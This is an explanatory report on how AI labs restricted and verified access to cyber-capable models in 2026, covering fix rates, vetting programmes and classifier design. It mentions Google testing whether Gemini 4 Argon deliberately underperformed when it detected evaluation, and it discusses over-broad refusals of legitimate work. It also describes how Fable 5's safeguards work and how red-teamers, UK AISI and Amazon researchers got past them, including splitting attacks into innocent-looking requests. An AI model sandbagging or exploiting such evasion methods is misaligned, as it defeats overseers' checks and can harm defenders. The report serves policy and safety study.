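Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders a head start over attackers. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers, as people had feared, but they also became a standard tool for protecting open-source software. Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the long run too, because they can fix bugs before releasing new code. It worried that a careless release could favour attackers in the years before then.

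Finding a flaw early protects users only if someone confirms it, reports it and writes a fix, and users install the fix. Suppose attackers will get a comparable model in 30 weeks. If a flaw waits 20 weeks to be checked, and the fix takes two weeks to write and another six to reach most users, those users are protected two weeks before attackers get the model. If the wait for checking grows to 25 weeks, the fix reaches them three weeks too late.

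That wait turned out to be Anthropic's main problem. Its public dashboard for its work on open-source software listed 37,966 possible flaws by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review. At about 900 reviews a month, their average since April, the firms would need more than two and a half years to get through the rest. Many of those will be duplicates, and Anthropic puts the most serious ones first, but clearing the queue would still take much longer than any likely head start.

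Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI was faster. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that the institute later found both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" that trend. By September 3, less than five months after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity on its own scale.

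A rival's success doesn't immediately end the head start, because OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra for advanced security work. Attackers need a model they can use freely, whether through a jailbreak, stolen weights or published weights.

Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw and exploit it on the many computers that haven't installed the fix yet. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that this makes known flaws in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones. Mythos Preview could write an exploit from little more than a flaw's public identifier and the code that fixed it.

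### How many flaws got fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that hides the details of the flaw but lets outsiders check later that Anthropic had found it by that date. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reviewed the ledger in November. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

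The share fixed is 217 ÷ (217 + 4,866), or about 4%. How much the head start achieved depends a good deal on what one counts, but judged by this share alone, it seems to have achieved very little.

| Count of open-source flaws | Fixed | Reported to maintainers | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, from the ledger of November 2 | 217 | 5,083 | 4% |
| Anthropic's dashboard, November 2 | 629 | 5,087 | 12% |
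| Anthropic's dashboard, May 22 | 97 | 1,596 | 6% |
| Anthropic, serious flaws only, May 22 | 75 | 530 | 14% |

The first two rows describe the same programme on the same day. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German technology site, explains that Anthropic's count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Only 217 of the 629 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. This difference in counting also affects the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 15 new fixes in the ledger since early September, while Anthropic's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period.

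The low share of flaws fixed also partly reflects how recent many reports are. Anthropic added thousands of entries to the ledger in September and October, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. But recent reports don't fully explain the low share, because 1,596 flaws had already been reported by May 22, according to the May figures in a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026). Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, only 39% of them would have been fixed after more than five months. The share could be higher only if many of the early reports later proved to be duplicates or mistakes.

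Anthropic's vulnerability reports can be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's count, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were awaiting a decision. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real covers only those that outside firms reviewed. The figure also includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

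The 4% figure counts a trivial bug the same as one that could shut down a hospital, so severity matters too. Claude tended to overstate how serious its findings were. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Contractors hired by Anthropic had earlier agreed exactly with Claude's ratings in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers know better how people use their software, so their lower figure is probably more useful.

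The ledger also leaves out the flaws partners fix in their own products, and those fixes may be Glasswing's most important result. Anthropic's May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That is more fixes than VulnCheck found in the whole ledger, and more than ten times as many as Mozilla found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Together, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. But most of these figures count flaws that were found but not necessarily fixed, and outsiders can't check them as they can the ledger.

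Mozilla and the open-source projects differ mainly in staffing. Mozilla pays people to fix Firefox, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Customers of another Anthropic product used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any business could buy, to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. That is more than three times the open-source total for the whole programme.

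The head start helped organisations that could fix their own code quickly much more than it helped software that depends on volunteers. More donations and more people to check reports might have fixed more vulnerabilities than a better model. Anthropic moved some way in this direction. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans for projects that ask for them, though the service also passes more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

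### Publicity, large companies and missing countries

Critics of GPT-2 had pointed out in 2019 that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. A week after the launch, VulnCheck found only one entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, that explicitly credited Glasswing. By November Garrity had traced 442 entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two flaws among them that attackers had used. He suspected an overhyped marketing campaign. In August he had told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that attackers weren't exploiting more flaws each year, even though the number reported had risen sharply.

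The low number of attacks could mean either that the flaws were never very useful to criminals or that maintainers fixed them before criminals found them, as the programme intended. People outside Anthropic, including the British government's testers and Mozilla's engineers, saw the model's abilities for themselves, which is a better answer to the charge of hype. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that such claims are a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was warranted in this case.

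The complaint about favouring large companies is harder to answer. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". That description leaves out about 40 other organisations. Still, the best-known partners were among the richest companies in the world, and they got a tool that smaller competitors couldn't buy. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them win customers as well as protect them. Amazon, Google and Broadcom had also made deals with Anthropic for computing capacity.

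These companies' software runs on billions of devices, so one fix at Microsoft or Apple can protect more people than thousands of fixes at small companies. That justifies inviting them first, but it doesn't explain why they needed free credits or why a small security firm willing to undergo the same checks had no way to apply.

Countries had a similar complaint. All eleven outside launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and Anthropic said the programme was partly meant to help America and its allies keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Anthropic pointed out that most of the new partners supply critical infrastructure to many others. It said it intended to expand the programme much further.

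Organizations without access to the model still get some of the benefit because they use some of the same software as the partners. A water company in a country with no Glasswing partner still gets the fixes to Windows or Linux. But it can't use the model to check software written only for its own pumps, and if it installs updates slowly, attackers can use each published fix to find a flaw it hasn't patched yet.

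## February to November 2026: access for users who prove who they are

A week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI offered an alternative to inviting partners. It planned to let thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams use its models with fewer restrictions if they verified their identities. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

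OpenAI had started the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers make many of the same requests, so better classifiers can't fully separate them. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that its models refused legitimate work as a result. If OpenAI knows who is asking, it can treat defenders and attackers differently.

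In April OpenAI added tiers, giving more access to users who passed stricter checks. Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new version of OpenAI's model that refused fewer requests for work such as vulnerability research.

OpenAI wanted to decide who got access by objective criteria, such as a verified identity. Applicants can look up such criteria and try to meet them, and a company can process far more people this way than it could choose by hand. But the launch was more selective than this reasoning implied, and at first only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI did not yet offer it to US government agencies, though it was in talks with them.

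### Differential access

Policy researchers at IAPS had already named this idea "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposed that developers give defenders more access to AI cyber capabilities than they give everyone else. The paper described three approaches: promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones by checking users, and denying the most dangerous ones to almost everyone by default. Even under the strictest approach, IAPS wanted some defenders to have access so they could prepare for attackers who later got similar tools.

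The checks resemble those in banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who its clients are and to keep watching for suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out the computing power used to train advanced AI. The labs' programmes of 2026 apply the idea to people who use a finished model, but each lab wrote its own standard, whereas banks follow one set by law.

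### How OpenAI checks an applicant

By autumn, Trusted Access for Cyber had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. It had two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and individuals could apply only for Blue.

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and pay for an eligible plan. Before the identity check, the applicant must turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, not a passkey stored on a phone. The key is a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy, and it responds only to the genuine website, so a criminal can't get in by stealing a password or luring the owner to a fake login page. OpenAI also verifies the key's model and rejects two models from one manufacturer.

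After that, the applicant verifies their identity and OpenAI reviews the request. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is hard to call objective. A volunteer who maintains a little-known piece of software can check whether a security key qualifies, but can't know how OpenAI will rate a contribution to the ecosystem.

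For organisations, an administrator submits the application and may have to describe the organisation's security skills, its planned defensive work and the OpenAI account it will use. Governments apply separately. Signing a contract or buying a product does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI leaves the extra access off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to turn it on for particular staff or for a particular project, which can't be the account's default project. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then switch Daybreak on before sending a request. A company that also runs a public chatbot on OpenAI's models has to keep the chatbot's traffic out of the approved project, because otherwise anyone using the chatbot might be able to get an exploit from it.

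The Blue level is for tasks such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a fix works. The Red level is for authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and controlled research into new flaws. The table shows how each level affects OpenAI's models.

| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
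| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

Independent researchers with Blue access therefore get the same refusals as the general public when they use Astra or anything newer, even after passing every check open to individuals. OpenAI says it is working to extend the lighter safeguards on Astra to Blue. For now, it verifies individuals much as it promised in April but reserves the fullest use of its best models for organisations.

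An organisation that connects to GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also list the internet addresses its requests will come from, and the model won't work from anywhere else. If the organisation doesn't let OpenAI keep its data, it must set up a system called Private Safety Processing as well.

Some safeguards still apply to approved users. The model can refuse a request, and OpenAI can block it, slow it, or send it to a different model. Users can report a mistaken block to support staff.

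### Google's Fairwind programme and Gemini 4 Argon

Google chose customers more by their importance to society than through an open application. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind programme on September 2 with more than 650 partners. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and makers of software that many others depend on, to give them an "adaptation window", or defenders' head start.

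The first model in the programme was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap system that Google paired with CodeMender, its tool for finding flaws and writing fixes. Customers outside Fairwind could use CodeMender only with publicly available models.

Four weeks later, Google used the programme for a much more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google withheld it from the public at first, as *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported, and gave it to a group of trusted defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Google's statement that the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world.

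Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that the defenders got Argon without its cyber guardrails. Since the model would not block their requests, Google had to rely on its choice of customers and the terms they accepted. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may use the cyber models for malware analysis, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and authorised attack simulations. They may give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams (penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission). They also have to track what those employees do, so customers do much of the monitoring.

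Google decided how to release Argon under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which defines a critical capability level as one at which a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards. The company had recently added a lower set of "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The same revision raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

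Google could not rule out that Argon had reached its critical levels in biology and cybersecurity, and took the same precautionary approach that Anthropic and OpenAI had used in 2025. In the section of its October safety report on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google also considered whether Argon had detected that it was being tested and deliberately done badly. This possibility makes dangers harder to rule out, because a low score might not reflect what the model can do.

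The report also covers tests of the safeguards for ordinary users. One set of tests measures whether the safeguards cover the harmful requests they are meant to catch, and another measures how well they withstand jailbreaks and how serious a successful jailbreak would be. In a separate assessment of AI research, Google found that Argon automated parts of the work, but people remained involved and the overall process had not sped up significantly.

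The first defenders had Argon before Google published this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's public account of its safety work, appeared on October 13, nearly two weeks after the release, so a hospital or power company that joined on the first day had to trust Google's description of the model.

Google next planned to offer Argon to developers who pay for its API and to subscribers of AI Ultra, an expensive consumer plan. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google set no date for general availability at the launch. Paying customers are easier to trace than anonymous users, but a subscription doesn't show that someone is a defender. The safeguards that Google removed for Fairwind therefore matter most once these customers get the model.

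### Anthropic's three levels of cyber access

Anthropic was slower to move from invitations to applications. In August 2026 its Cyber Verification Program still covered only Opus and Sonnet models. SecurityWeek reported that the company would first ease restrictions on using those models to check and rank flaws, and would add Mythos-class models later. On October 6 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three, all of which include Mythos.

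| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default for organisations | 75 | 25 |
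| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline and anything that causes physical damage. A power company's testers may therefore use Claude to look for a way into the company's control systems, but not to damage the turbines those systems control.

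An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both have to describe their security work. An independent researcher who passes these modest checks can use Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model class for security, although writing exploits still requires Red Team Access.

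Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that attacking systems is their job. A company's own testing team has to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It must also prove that the company has a serious security programme, using a current security certificate, the relevant part of an annual report, or a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. The team must show its skill through professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report.

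An established testing firm needs less paperwork. One recent credit in the CVE list that names the firm is enough evidence. A firm with neither such a credit nor a recognised accreditation has to be at least a year old, employ two or more certified testers and supply proof of recent client work. This excludes a skilled tester who works alone and has published nothing under a company name.

Specialized Access has the strictest review, which Anthropic conducts together with the US government for each organisation. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. The companies that Anthropic had picked for Project Glasswing in the spring kept the highest level of access, because they moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

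Anthropic's test scores help explain why it included Opus 5.5, a model anyone can buy, in the same programme. With its safeguards removed, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, which was higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 (61.7%) but lower than the later Mythos 5.2 (76.3%). Restricting only the Mythos models would therefore not have contained the danger.

### Access for biologists

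Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers whose work its biology safeguards interrupt. The program grew out of an earlier arrangement in which Anthropic approved some biology researchers to use Mythos 5. Since the autumn, researchers have been able to apply to use the advanced biological abilities of newer Mythos models.

Protein design is one of those abilities. Anthropic gave its models 24 hours to design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common first step in developing a drug. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, compared with 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. This ability is useful to drug developers, but parts of the same knowledge could help someone make a toxin.

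It's harder to define a legitimate user in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can produce a contract from the owner of the system under attack, and that permission separates the test from a crime. A virus such as influenza has no owner who could give a researcher similar permission. An AI lab has to judge the researcher's institution, purpose and laboratory controls instead, and a mistake could harm people far beyond one company's network. This is a reason to keep the two programmes separate, since trustworthy security staff may have no legitimate reason to ask how to culture a virus.

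### What customers give up in return

Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention rule for Mythos-class models in June 2026, as iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported. Anthropic also requires everyone in the Cyber Verification Program to accept retention unless their organisation already has an exemption. Exempt organisations can use all the programme's models for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data.

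Records matter because an attacker can split an attack into requests that each look innocent. One request might ask how to list the programs running on a server, and another, days later, might ask why one of those programs crashes. A classifier that reads only the second might classify the request as ordinary debugging, but an investigator with records of both can see that someone is working towards a break-in.

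The customer takes on a risk in exchange. Security staff send an AI model some of their employer's most sensitive information, including source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. An archive of such conversations from many companies would be valuable to a thief. Contracts or legal duties also forbid some organisations from leaving this material with a supplier.

A government might want the records too. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts". Once Anthropic stores a conversation, a court might order the company to hand it over. That matters especially to foreign companies and public bodies whose unfixed flaws would interest American intelligence agencies.

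The requirement has also limited where customers can use the programme. Anthropic wants people to review alerts from its automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service did not yet support such reviews in October, so Anthropic admitted only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption. On one of Google's cloud services, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

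OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't entitle a customer to zero data retention or end an arrangement the customer already has, though GPT-6 Cyber has an extra processing requirement. Anthropic's planned system, which would keep the records on a customer's own infrastructure, may be a better compromise. It would let automated checks examine past conversations without creating one large archive at Anthropic.

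### Refusals, small teams and applicants abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about how to get access than Anthropic did for Glasswing in April. But published criteria give a rejected applicant little power to challenge the decision.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for Blue, and organisations and governments | Organisations, through their Google Cloud account team | Individuals for Defense Access, and organisations |
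| Who decides | OpenAI | Google, after background checks | Anthropic, with the US government for the top level |
| What a rejected applicant can do | Try again if the system allows it | Google promises a reply only to eligible applicants who meet its criteria | Reapply after seven days |
| Serving outside customers | Banned, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme | Partners may not share or sell access | Needs separate approval for each service or product |

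OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain what caused it, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a fraudster could use a detailed explanation to pass next time. But a second person could review the evidence without disclosing the checks to the applicant.

Anthropic's seven-day rule is more generous, and the company suggests reapplying with stronger evidence. If an organisation asks for too high a level but qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower level while the review continues. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. At either company, an applicant's main recourse is to ask again.

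These checks burden small teams more than large companies. A bank already has security certificates, company-controlled laptops and staff who can configure an account. A three-person testing firm has to obtain them, and for Red Team Access it also needs background checks on its staff and controls on what leaves its network. An individual applying to OpenAI has to buy at least one hardware key and pay for a plan. That is a small expense for most professionals, but some volunteer maintainers earn nothing from their work.

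The models have also become cheaper. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of what it charged for Mythos Preview. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work. It planned to start with a small number of larger grants, so most volunteers would not benefit at first.

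For applicants outside the United States, a company's decision can depend on the country as well as the person. OpenAI can't approve people in regions where it doesn't offer Daybreak. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment among the reasons for refusal, along with the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. An honest security firm might therefore be refused because its government could force it to share the tool.

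Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. These customers defend important systems, but they also have reasons to attack other people's. Anthropic can't tell from their identity alone whether they will use the model for defence or attack.

Specialized Access creates a more direct difficulty for foreign applicants, such as a European grid operator, because the review involves the US government. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. Fairwind has partners around the world, but Google still decides which of them get a particular model.

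### Stolen accounts, resale and the evidence of misuse

Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may later use it. This is why so many of the conditions concern keys and passwords. An API key, the code a program uses to connect to a model, works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic required customers with Defense Access to replace these keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for half a week on average and seven days at most. An attacker with an automated system can still do a lot in that time.

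Anthropic will therefore bar API keys for Defense Access from December 15, 2026, and it requires workspaces with either higher level to disable such keys. Programs must instead obtain temporary credentials from a system that verifies their identity. The company will also require phishing-resistant sign-in, which people with the higher levels already need.

Under OpenAI's rules for individuals, someone who loses their hardware keys can use a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours before completing the recovery. The wait gives the real owner time to notice if a thief is trying to take over the account. A person who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't bypass the protection.

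None of this prevents an approved user from selling access. OpenAI and Google ban it, but a ban only works if the company can detect the sale. A reseller could pass every identity check, keep the security key and forward strangers' requests from an approved computer. The lab would see requests that seemed to come from the approved user. To detect the resale, it would have to notice an unusual volume of requests, or work that doesn't match the user's application for access.

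Legitimate security firms present a related problem because they sell the results of their work. Anthropic lets an approved firm's staff use Claude on a customer's systems if the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It has since started accepting applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Access remains unavailable for products that let customers write their own instructions. These distinctions are sensible because a customer who can write the instructions effectively has the firm's level of access without having passed the same checks.

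The labs also have to trust users who say they have permission to test a system. Applicants can prove their name and profession in advance, but the owner of each new target has to agree to the test. OpenAI and Anthropic make this authorisation a condition of use, but a model given a file labelled as a signed contract usually can't confirm it with the owner.

There is little public evidence about how often approved users abuse their access. The three companies' programme descriptions explain who may join and what users must not do, but give no figures for misuse by people who passed the checks. The best-known failure, the unauthorised access to Mythos that Bloomberg reported in April, dates from the invitation-only programme.

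OpenAI has disclosed that it found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to apply again under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

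## June 2026: one model in two versions, withdrawn on government order and restored

A lab that shares a dangerous capability only with vetted customers still has to decide what everyone else gets. On June 9, 2026, nine weeks after saying it would keep Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for any customer and Claude Mythos 5 for the partners in Project Glasswing. Both versions use the same weights, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block its most dangerous abilities, while Mythos 5 does not have the cybersecurity safeguards.

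Three days later the US government restricted both models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer in the world. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### Why Anthropic split the model

The new model, Mythos 5, was better at attacking software than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous to sell. On Anthropic's Firefox exploit test, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic then sold to the public.

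In its system card for the two models, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its compliance framework's two cyber risk tiers, because the model could not run entire operations alone using new attack methods. The company chose to add stronger safeguards anyway.

In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an invented engineered disease. Three teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for their missing expertise.

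Fable 5 therefore redirects most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, along with risky cybersecurity requests. It also redirects requests suspected of being part of distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

A fourth safeguard limited help with building frontier AI models, and at first users could not see when it was active. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguard visible. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to study, but honest users then get worse answers without knowing why.

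### How the classifiers decide

Fable 5's cyber safeguards check requests in two stages. First, a small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it works. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second AI model trained to recognise misuse, and the system combines the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this system on harmful exchanges and on attacks written by automated red-teamers. It concentrated on long tasks in which the model uses tools, because those are the most useful for large-scale attacks.

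When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. In the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has set up a fallback. With a fallback, a mistaken block does less harm because the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

After Fable's return, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers try to tell apart.

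| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
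| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, while accepting some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests to maintain what it calls a safety margin. Any dividing line will misclassify some requests, so the company sets it among those that are probably harmless and allows only those that look very clearly safe. This catches more of the harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because a request that gets slightly past the line is still probably harmless.

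Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards, but still chose to release early with overly broad blocks and narrow them later.

### What a stricter classifier costs

A wide margin blocks many harmless requests for each malicious one, mainly because attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It blocks 99 malicious requests and 19,998 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 200 blocked requests is malicious.

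The table compares that classifier with a looser and a stricter setting, again with invented numbers.

| Setting | Share of malicious requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | About 5,000 |
| Original | 99% | 2% | 1 | 19,998 |
| Stricter | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 on average | 49,995 |

Moving from the looser setting to the original one stops four more malicious requests and blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones, or 3,750 for each malicious request stopped. Moving to the stricter setting stops 0.9 more on average and blocks another 29,997 harmless ones, or about 33,000 for each malicious request stopped. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified if the malicious one would have produced a new way into hospital systems, but it isn't if the request would have found a bug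 that free software also finds.

These numbers hold only if each attacker asks once. If every malicious request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A working jailbreak is worse because it can succeed repeatedly, which makes the average catch rate a poor guide to how often its user's requests will be caught. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule is partly meant to help it catch such attacks.

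Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption but not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and a biologist or security engineer would see far more fallbacks than someone writing marketing copy.

Zvi Mowshowitz defended the strict setting in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that customers were never going to get Mythos, so without Fable they would have had Opus 100% of the time instead of about 5%. This is a good argument for most customers, but not for a biologist whose questions nearly all go to Opus anyway.

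### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic tested the safeguards with an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 that would not refuse harmful tasks. It could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7.

The launch announcement also said that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, most of that testing targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The contest on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, compared with about 100,000 for the Opus 4.8 contest, and none succeeded. Participants in both contests lacked two advantages that real attackers would have. Anthropic denied them API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind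 a conversation after a block.

UK AISI made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous work by top experts, but not to stop every attack. It planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. Until June 12, Anthropic alone decided whether this protection was good enough for a model of this kind.

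### The order of June 12

Amazon was a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. Soon after the launch, its researchers reported that they had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fable had identified several software flaws for the researchers and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one.

The report reached the government on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day, but added that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. Axios reported in *How Amazon and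 the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

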